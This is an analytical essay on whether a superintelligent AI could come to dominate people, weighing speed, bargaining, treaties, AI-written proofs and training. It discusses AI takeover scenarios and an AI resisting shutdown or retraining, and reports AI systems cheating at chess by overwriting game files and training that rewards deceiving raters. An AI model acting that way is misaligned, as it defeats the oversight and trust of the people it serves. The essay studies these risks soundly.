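In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). It could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they try.

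Humans think little or no faster than chimpanzees, because the two species' neurons work in much the same way. A chimpanzee whose brain ran 100 times faster would get through a day's thinking in under 15 minutes, but it presumably wouldn't discover physics. Humans' advantage lies in the quality of their thinking and how well they pool it. Greater speed could therefore give AI a kind of advantage over people that people never had over apes.

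The speed advantage is the easiest to put into numbers. At 100 times human speed, a system would experience a year in 3.65 days. If a person took ten seconds to answer its question, it would wait the equivalent of 17 minutes. If officials went home for a weekend, it would have the equivalent of more than six months to plan. An emergency law that took parliament 60 days to pass would take the equivalent of 16 years for the system.

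Bostrom's case that machines could reach such speeds starts with the hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at about 120 metres per second, according to Shortform's summary of his book. A processor that runs at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron's top firing rate. This suggests that biology sets a much lower speed limit than electronics does, though a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once and one processor cycle accomplishes very little.

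A fast mind would still have to wait for events outside it. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system, which might cope partly by being very small or by working in a virtual environment. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the nine months to less than three days, but growing the cells still takes a month, so the project goes about nine times faster. If half the time were spent waiting, the project would go almost twice as fast. The advantage would be greatest in work that needs few experiments, such as mathematics, programming or planning a campaign against an opponent.

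Copying would give AI an advantage in numbers. The human population took 48 years to grow from four billion to eight billion, and each new person had to learn to talk, whereas a company can double its copies of a trained AI by doubling the computers that run them. Bostrom's collective superintelligence is best at work that can be divided into separate parts. A thousand copies could examine a thousand possible drugs at once, but if the second half of an argument depends on how the first half turns out, they would still have to finish the first half before writing the second.

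A machine also doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Size is a problem for brains partly because their signals are slow. A signal travelling at 120 metres per second takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time, so in principle parts of a machine could be in different cities and still exchange signals about as quickly as the two sides of a human brain. Such a machine would need a lot of electricity, but its energy wouldn't have to come from food, as a brain's does.

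Quality is harder to argue for, because nobody can describe in detail a thought that people are unable to have. Bostrom suggests that an AI might have talents that no animal has evolved, comparable to the human talent for interpreting what we see. People recognise a face at a glance but have to work through a long computer program line by line. A machine might take in the whole program as easily as we recognise a face. This is plausible, but it's a guess about what designers might achieve. The claims about speed and copying follow from how computers already work.

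### Can the leap from apes to humans happen only once?

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap from apes to humans was exceptional because humans acquired abilities that apes lack altogether. He emphasises two: symbolic language, which lets people represent and communicate complex concepts, and technology that each generation improves. He calls both "zero-to-one" differences. A species can go from having no physics to having physics only once, for example, and after that it can only improve it.

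Astronomers can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only improve the predictions slightly. Biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection. People already harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, whereas other animals harvest only what they digest. An AI could increase that total, but humanity already does so most years, and Vinding doesn't think further increases could compare with the original leap. He adds that the leaps in knowledge and energy use both came largely through culture, so a better brain in one machine wouldn't be enough to repeat them.

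The planets are a less reassuring example than they seem, because a small improvement in predictive accuracy can involve a large change in understanding. By the late nineteenth century, Newton's theory predicted their motion almost perfectly, except that Mercury's orbit shifted by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, about one-eightieth of a degree. Explaining that error took general relativity, a completely different account of space, time and gravity. People who had only Newton's theory couldn't have said in advance what the new one would allow them to do.

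Domination doesn't require crossing a new threshold either. Colonisers and the people they colonised both had language and inherited technology, but the better-armed side often won. Even if Vinding is right that the leap from apes to humans can't be repeated, people could still lose control to AI that had the same basic abilities at a much higher level.

There may also be thresholds that people haven't noticed, just as a chimpanzee can't list the sciences it lacks. This reply is weak on its own, because it could be made about any mind at any level and so gives no evidence that another threshold exists. But the ability to copy skills is at least one candidate, since developers can copy software exactly, while nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another.

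In another essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding argues that better thinking would bring less power than people expect. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. He says most machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even perfect engineering could make them only 2.5 to about 7 times as efficient. He points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly steady, and even declined modestly.

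Vinding's physical limits matter more for economic growth than for who makes the decisions. Whoever controls a power station gains influence from it, even if it is no more efficient than before. In a contest over existing machines, the limits would apply to both sides.

### What chess suggests about the room above humans

Chess is one of the few activities in which people have measured ability from beginners to machines far better than any human. Vinding uses it to challenge the picture in which all humans sit close together on a line that continues far beyond them. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is *D* points below the opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

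*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Two equal players each expect ½. A player 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9%.

In Vinding's figures, an early beginner has a chess rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating any human has achieved, and estimates put the best possible chess machine at around 3600. The best human is therefore only about 700 points below that estimated limit and more than 2,500 points above a beginner.

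| Weaker player | Stronger player | Approximate gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his peak | Best possible machine | 700 | 1.7% |
| A player in the middle of the "Expert" class | Carlsen at his peak | 780 | 1.1% |
| An early beginner | Carlsen at his peak | 2,500 | About one point in 1.8 million games |

The slow rise of chess programs from novice to world champion fits this view, especially since the rise required about a million times more computing power. Progress above the human level can also look modest. According to Vinding, DeepMind's AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, an older kind of chess program, and drew the other 72. That 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The real lead may have been smaller, because Stockfish's author complained that the match used a year-old version on hardware that didn't suit it.

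Chess is a clear counterexample to the idea that the range of human ability must be tiny compared with the room above it, but it doesn't show that AI that surpasses humans would be safe. The gap between Carlsen and the best possible machine is small compared with the whole human range, yet it would decide nearly every game. In a 100-game match, Carlsen could expect about 1.7 points, perhaps three draws and no wins.

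Chess also has features that keep the gap small. With perfect play a game is probably a draw, so a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a mistake, which limits how much better than a very good player anyone can be. The estimate of 3600 is also uncertain, because nobody has seen perfect play and programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs rather than people. Business, war and science have no known equivalent of a perfect game. Unlike chess players, who have a fixed set of pieces, participants in these fields can invent new weapons or products.

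The rules of chess also protect the slower player, because the players alternate moves. Outside chess, a system that thought 100 times faster could often act several times before its opponent replied. Even a mediocre chess player would be hard to beat if allowed three moves in a row. Vinding says that chess is only one example and not the full picture, and that his argument doesn't justify complacency about AI.

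### Could people understand a mind above their own?

Robin Hanson, an economist, expects people to understand a lot about minds much more capable than their own. The comparison with apes often includes the idea that a superintelligence would baffle people as much as human institutions baffle chimpanzees. Hanson rejects a version of this idea in which future machines are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. In a passage that Vinding quotes, he says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. He expects people to do better because they can think abstractly and have sciences, including psychology and computer science, that apply to many possible minds.

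The technologist Ramez Naam makes the same argument with an extreme example, a "Matrioshka Brain", a hypothetical computer built around a star to use all its energy. People can already calculate limits on how much computing it could do. They also know that brains around different stars could exchange messages no faster than light. The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a question and its answer would take over eight years to travel between brains at the two stars, however intelligent they were. Naam adds that economics and game theory would help explain how programs inside such a brain competed for its limited resources.

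Hanson and Naam are convincing about general limits, but people can know the limits on a mind without knowing what it will do. Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour, even when the best possible machine is playing, but this would do almost nothing to help them beat the machine. To stay in control, people would have to understand an AI's particular plans well enough to notice a dangerous one.

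The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but people could make up for that with technology. If he is right, quality superintelligence in the strict sense doesn't exist, and what looks like it is a combination of speed and memory.

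Part of the case for universality is that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any calculation that a computer can, one step at a time. But a person who completed one step per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to work through a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. A person can also follow every step correctly without knowing what the calculation is for. Deutsch's argument is therefore some reason to expect that people could eventually understand what a superintelligence had done, but much less reason to expect that they could understand what it was about to do in time to decide whether to allow it.

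### Can mathematicians still follow AI's proofs?

AI now produces mathematical proofs that specialists struggle to read, which is some evidence about how large the gap could be. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a month to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one person about 60 years.

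OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within about a day (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two others, and the company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about the unchecked majority, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

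Reading the manuscripts is not always a practical alternative to Lean. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his work. But according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof, and it hadn't yet passed review.

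A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows even more clearly that people can check a proof without fully understanding it. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with its model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He chose the approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026)).

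The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes four checks of his own, which also found no errors. In one, an independently written program checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

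No gorilla can check a human plan in any way like this. Lean's logical core is a small program that people wrote, and it can check a proof far too long for anyone to read. This fits Hanson's view, since abstract thought gave people a way to test the work of a system that had outpaced them. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to make sure the statement is the intended one. Researchers did this for the Riemann proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a different issue with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

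Mathematicians have begun to understand the Riemann proof too. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). That removed more than 99% of the code, so most of the original length was clutter. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements without proving any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. As of early December, people had good reason to believe the hypothesis was true, but they did not have a complete, readable proof that independent experts had reviewed.

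This looks more like a gap in speed and volume than in quality. Mathematicians seem able to understand the ideas once somebody has sorted them out, as Deutsch would expect, and Alpöge thinks most of his own argument will prove unnecessary. But mathematicians have relied heavily on AI to sort the ideas out. The systems that wrote these proofs also fall well short of superintelligence as this debate defines it, so we can't tell from them how well people would follow a superintelligent AI.

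Some philosophers would say that AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. That may be the right standard for mathematics. As the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." But the standard is a poor guide to who would have power. If an AI found a quick way to break the codes that protect bank transfers, the method would work even if nobody understood it.

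Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, and neither do military strategy or company management. No program can certify that a plan to reorganise a country's electricity grid is safe and does only what its designer claims. People could try the plan in one town first, but a trial would take months and might miss a danger that appears only when the whole country depends on the system. They could ask a second AI to review the plan, but they would have to know whether they could trust that AI.

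## Does it matter that humans can plan, bargain and coordinate?

People can check an AI's work, which gorillas can't do with human plans. The gorillas' ancestors couldn't foresee that some of their relatives' descendants would clear forests with chainsaws. They also couldn't offer early humans anything in return for leaving the forest alone, or agree among themselves to resist. People have been warning each other about machines taking control since at least Turing's remarks in 1951. They can pass laws and sign treaties, and they can already talk to AI systems.

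Humans' ability to plan, bargain and coordinate is a better reason than most to doubt the comparison with gorillas, because it probably affects who ends up in control. Humans dominate gorillas largely because they can plan and cooperate on a large scale. But a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and negotiating too. These abilities therefore weaken the comparison only if they still help the party that is worse at them.

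### Why people don't trade with ants

Optimists sometimes suggest that an advanced AI would trade with people instead of killing them, and pessimists answer that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the pessimists are wrong to assume that ants have nothing people want, or that people could simply take what they want from them. Ants could mainly offer work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, looking for smoke inside walls, or keeping other insects off crops. People can't get this work by killing the ants.

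Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if the ants accepted sugar. She raises the daily wage to $5 because the ants might want more than just enough food to live on in exchange for giving up foraging.

She then estimates how much work the colony could do. If it takes three weeks to strip the meat from a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams, so the ants could clear them for $5 a day. A human cleaner charges around $35 an hour for light cleaning in the United States. Her figures are guesses, but the ants could cost five times as much and still be cheaper than one hour of human cleaning. Floor cleaning is also one of the jobs where ants have the least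 advantage over people.

In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Even a simple message, such as telling ants to leave the house immediately, would help both sides, because people could then put out a plate of honey in the garden instead of poison. An AI could communicate with people, so this barrier to trade wouldn't exist.

Grace acknowledges that language may not be the only obstacle to trading with ants. They may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. A superintelligence might likewise have ideas that people can't grasp, but she doubts that trade requires both sides to share all their concepts. This seems right for simple deals, since a tourist can buy fruit at a market without understanding anything else the seller says.

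She also concedes, more importantly, that AI may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. They could still offer to get out of the way, but the AI would have no reason to give them more in return than the resources it would need to remove them.

### Monkeys that sell back stolen phones

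Some animals bargain with people without using language. Around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, wild long-tailed macaques steal visitors' glasses, shoes and phones, then exchange them for food, usually with temple staff. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (Leca, Gunst and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 5,000 attempted thefts filmed over 273 days.

People tried to bargain after 99% of thefts of electronic devices and wallets, but after only 8% of thefts of empty containers, such as phone cases. The older monkeys seem to have learned the difference. When the researchers offered monkeys a choice between a hat or shoe and a pair of glasses or a phone, adults took the more valuable object 70 times out of 80, while juveniles took it 45 times out of 80, which is close to chance. Adults holding something valuable also waited for more food before giving it back,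 and more often rejected the snack they liked least. They completed 92% of their attempted exchanges.

The macaques have probably done this for at least 30 years. Their bargaining power comes from being able to keep or break something people value, but they get only a small part of that value. Replacing a phone might cost a visitor hundreds of dollars, but the monkey gives it back for an egg or a bag of fruit.

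The monkeys also have no influence over how people run the temple. The staff could fence them out or have them removed if the thefts became intolerable. People might similarly strike many small bargains with a superintelligence while it made all the decisions that mattered most to them.

### How much the weaker side can keep

Economists and political scientists have studied what happens when one party to a negotiation could use force. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight. War destroys lives and property, so two countries could both do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome they expect from a war without fighting it.

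Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, the stronger side wins all of it with probability *p*. Fighting does harm worth *a* to the stronger side and *b* to the weaker side. On average, a fight is worth *p* − *a* to the stronger side and 1 − *p* − *b* to the weaker side. These are their outside options, meaning what each side would get without an agreement. Both sides prefer a deal to a fight if the stronger side's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

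For example, suppose two sides are fighting over something worth 1. The stronger side would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is then worth 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.3 to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting, and leaves the weaker side at least 0.3.

Now suppose the stronger side would win with probability 0.98 and fighting would cost it only 0.01. It will accept no less than 0.97, so the weaker side can keep at most 0.03. If fighting would still cost the weaker side 0.1, a fight is worth less than nothing to it (0.02 − 0.1), so it would rather surrender everything than fight. Two rational parties might well still reach a peaceful deal, but that deal would not preserve the weaker side's position.

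Three per cent might be enough for people to live well, depending on how large the total is. The world economy produces roughly $110 trillion a year, and three per cent of that is about $400 for each of the world's eight billion people. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, the same share would be about $40,000 each. People would still depend on the AI, as gorillas in a well-funded park depend on humans.

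In Fearon's model, each side's cost of fighting is relative to what it would gain by winning. Suppose a fight would cost an AI one unit of resources. If the AI valued everything people have at 100 units, the cost would be 0.01, as in the example. If it valued everything at only five units, the cost would be 0.2, and the AI would accept any share above 0.78. People could therefore get better terms from an AI that had little use for what they owned, as long as they could still make fighting costly.

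### Why deals fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties may fight even though a better deal exists. They may disagree about who would win, or be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

In one of his examples, two parties are dividing $100, and fighting costs each of them $20. If both know that their chances are equal, a fight is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. But if each is sure of winning, each demands at least $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Being honest can also weaken a party's position. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

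In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that people and AIs would be especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a conflict, because nobody can convert a multiple-choice test score into those odds and there has never been such a conflict to learn from. People may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools and so put their own chance of winning at 100%, which would make them unwilling to bargain.

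The problem of trust can arise even when both sides know exactly how strong each is. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Living side by side for years doesn't help either, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

Trust is harder still when one side is getting stronger. Suppose people and an AI will divide something worth 1 this year and again next year. The AI would have a 0.3 probability of winning a fight this year and a 0.9 probability next year. Each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, and the winner of a fight this year would keep everything in both years.

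Fighting now is worth 1.2 to people (0.7 × 2 − 0.2). If they wait, the AI can give them at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year it will be strong enough to leave them nothing, because fighting will then be worse for them than getting nothing. They therefore do better by fighting now, even if the AI offers them everything this year.

Both sides would do better under a deal that gave people 0.7 in each year than they could expect to do by fighting. People would get 1.4 instead of 1.2, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of 0.4. The deal fails because nothing would make the AI honour it in the second year. In Fearon's account, a declining country may start such a war only because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

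Goldstein thinks AI makes this problem unusually severe, because AI capabilities can rise quickly and unpredictably. Some of the concessions people would most want from an AI would also change the balance of power. If an AI agreed to let people install an off switch, for example, it would be weaker in every later negotiation.

Human enemies often limit a war by refusing to cross lines both sides recognise, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein points out that this may not work with AIs. They might have no cities or civilians of their own, so they would have no reason to expect the same in return if they spared human cities.

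His analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power. He says such models don't apply to a dramatically stronger party, because it would lose almost nothing in a conflict. The superintelligence in the gorilla comparison would probably be that much stronger than people. Bargaining would therefore help people most before the gap became very wide, but power would also be shifting fastest then, and promises would be hardest to trust.

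### People who bargained and still lost

The peoples Europeans colonised could plan, negotiate and form alliances as well as their conquerors could. Many still lost their land and independence, and their bargains often failed for the reasons Fearon describes.

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's small Spanish force captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who offered a room full of gold and silver for his freedom. His subjects delivered the ransom. The Spanish kept it and executed him in 1533. Atahualpa had worked out what his captors wanted, but he had no way to make them keep their side of the bargain once they had the treasure.

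The Lakota, a Native American people of the northern Great Plains, negotiated from a much stronger position. After they and their allies had fought the US army for two years, the government agreed in 1868 to abandon several forts and guaranteed them a large territory that included the Black Hills. An expedition found gold there in 1874. By then, settlers and railways were spreading and hunters were destroying the buffalo the Lakota depended on. Congress broke that agreement in 1877 by taking the Black Hills, and the Supreme Court did not order compensation until 1980.

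Trade didn't reliably protect people either. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations, and some colonies accepted Native American shell beads as money. But when settlers wanted farmland more than furs, the trade gave them little reason to leave Native Americans on their land.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weaker evidence than it may seem that greater capability is enough to win, because allies and disease helped the Spanish. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with only a few hundred soldiers. When he besieged the Aztec capital two years later, most of his army came from Tlaxcala and other states that wanted to defeat the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. The Spanish hadn't planned the epidemic, and it had nothing to do with their intelligence.

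The Tlaxcalans' choice is probably the more useful warning about AI. They joined the newly arrived Spanish against an enemy they knew and received some privileges for it, but they ended up under Spanish rule too. An AI wouldn't need to defeat a united humanity if some people thought it could help them against their rivals. The ability to form alliances would help people only if they didn't use it mainly against each other.

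Some peoples did keep their independence. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europe and defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. But it could buy from rival suppliers and use the same weapons as the invaders. People might similarly be able to use AI against AI, if they had systems they could trust.

### Could contracts keep the peace?

To address the problem of trust, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that governments give capable AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

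Under present law, AIs are the property of the companies that make them. If a company could have an AI whose goals matched its own by 80%, it would usually want to switch off or retrain one that matched by only 40%. The AI would have a reason to resist, because it couldn't achieve its goals if the company shut it down or changed them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The numbers below are illustrative, with the result for humans first in each pair.

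| | The AI stays peaceful | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and each get 1.

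Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to switch it off. A treaty in which both sides promised only not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the victim of a breach could not sue if it had been destroyed. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor a very large number of small exchanges. For example, people might give an AI computing power for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce deals of that size, and each one would leave both sides better off.

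Suppose trade adds 4 to each side's result when both stay peaceful, raising it from 3 to 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so neither side wants to attack as long as it expects the other to stay peaceful. Fearon's point about gunslingers also no longer applies, because each side now gains more by keeping its partner alive than by killing it. But trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first (1) than by staying peaceful (0).

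Property would also give an AI something to lose, which would make fines and other penalties possible. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still arise in many ways. One worry is that AIs would use their earnings to become more powerful, though Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely to be dangerous than it sounds.

The proposal depends on how much people can offer in trade. If trade added only 1 instead of 4, each side would get 4 from staying peaceful but still get 5 from attacking a peaceful partner, so the dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to remain valuable for longer than many people think, partly because an AI might pay people to do less important tasks and save its own time for more important ones.

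In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), however, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that people could offer a superintelligence anything it couldn't get with fewer resources on its own. Human workers need food, land and energy, and a superintelligence might have better uses for all three. The two pairs are partly discussing different machines, since Salib and Goldstein's argument applies even to AIs that are only moderately powerful. Both pairs could be right if trade kept the peace with AIs of roughly human ability but stopped doing so as the AIs improved.

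Contracts also need courts that can enforce them. A judge can fine an AI only if someone can take its money. If AIs became much more powerful than every human institution, a human's contract would be worth about as much as the treaty of 1868, unless the AIs had reasons to uphold the law. They might have such reasons if they relied on the same courts to settle disputes among themselves, but they could also set up courts that excluded people.

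### Are people coordinating over AI?

Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, people can also agree with each other about how to build more capable AI, or whether to build it yet. Countries managed something similar under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they phased out nearly all of the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers had developed substitutes for those chemicals, whereas an AI company that slows down may have nothing to replace the lead it gives up.

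Coordination over AI was loose by autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

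The United States and China have also started talking about AI. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

These steps could reduce the first of Fearon's problems. An outside auditor can tell a company's rivals and the government what its systems can do, and an incident channel makes one country less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. The steps do much less to build trust. A company that signed the accord can ignore it without breaking any law, and has a reason to do so if it thinks the others will.

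Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to address shifting power. Trump rejected slowing down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

Rival countries could fight each other before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's model to this case and argues that the risk is significant. If a country expects its rival to become permanently stronger, it may see the present as its last chance to act, and the rival can't convincingly promise not to use its future power. People would have the same problem bargaining with an AI, but two governments can at least inspect each other's data centres and track shipments of advanced chips.

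AI agents have also coordinated with each other, sometimes in ways their developers didn't intend, so people can't assume they could play many separate AIs off against one another. Agreements among people have an advantage over any later bargain with a superintelligence, because governments could enforce them without the AI's cooperation, but only while people still controlled the chips and the power supply.

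## Does it matter that humans build and train AI?

People can make agreements about AI before it becomes dangerous because they are building it, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. AI companies choose what their systems learn from, test them before release, and own or rent the computers that run them.

Bostrom acknowledges this difference, writing that people get to make the first move, but he doesn't expect the advantage to last. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) summarises him as saying that a superintelligent descendant of the first AI with general intelligence would resist changes to its goals, much as people resist brainwashing.

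Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, points out that the gorillas' ancestors did give rise to humans, and imagines today's gorillas meeting to discuss whether this was a good idea. They conclude that it was a terrible one. The joke fairly illustrates that producing a more intelligent species doesn't by itself bring any control over it. But those ancestors produced humans only by having offspring. They chose none of their descendants' traits and didn't know there was anything to choose.

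Whether it matters that humans build AI therefore depends on what they can actually do as its makers. To some extent, people can choose an AI's goals, understand how it works, stop it if it goes wrong, and decide not to build it. The gorillas' ancestors could do none of these things.

### What training does to a system's goals

A modern AI's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, not on instructions that engineers write line by line. These numbers start out more or less random. Developers give the system examples or tasks and score its responses, and a program then adjusts each number slightly in whichever direction would have improved the score. After an enormous number of adjustments, the system scores well. Nobody has written a goal into it, and developers can't identify one by inspecting the numbers.

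Systems with different goals can get equally good scores in training, and sometimes a system with the wrong goal scores better. Suppose raters grade a system's answers to 1,000 questions, and the raters are mistaken about 50 of them. A system that always gave the true answer would score 950, while one that gave whatever answer the raters would believe would score 1,000. Training would favour the second system, even though the company wanted an honest one. If the raters made no mistakes, both systems would score 1,000, and the company couldn't tell from the scores which one it had built.

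Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, mentions a study in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or getting their moves from a separate chess program. These methods can win, but they are presumably not what anyone who asks for a game of chess wants.

People can also ask for the wrong thing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if people can't easily interfere with a machine, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. Midas got exactly what he asked for, so training a machine to follow requests better wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake.

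Russell is fairly hopeful that companies will work hard on both problems, since they have money at stake. He says that if a household robot found the fridge empty and cooked the family cat for the children's dinner, that one incident would end the domestic robot industry. That financial incentive is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that customers can see, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix faults that stay hidden until a system is powerful.

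The people who build AI also choose what it learns from. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton complains that developers train language models on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which he wouldn't use to teach a child to read. He thinks choosing the material more carefully would make AI less dangerous but wouldn't solve the whole problem.

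### Natural selection and contraception

Natural selection is the only process that has produced general intelligence so far, and people don't pursue what it favoured. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the argument that writers on AI draw from this. Genes spread when their carriers leave more surviving offspring and other relatives, so selection favoured people who enjoyed sex. Their descendants invented contraception, which let them enjoy sex without pregnancy. If selection didn't produce minds that care about spreading their genes, training might not produce machines that care about what their developers reward.

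In this argument, humans are the counterpart of AI. They are an intelligent product that stopped serving the process that made them, and people fear AI will do the same.

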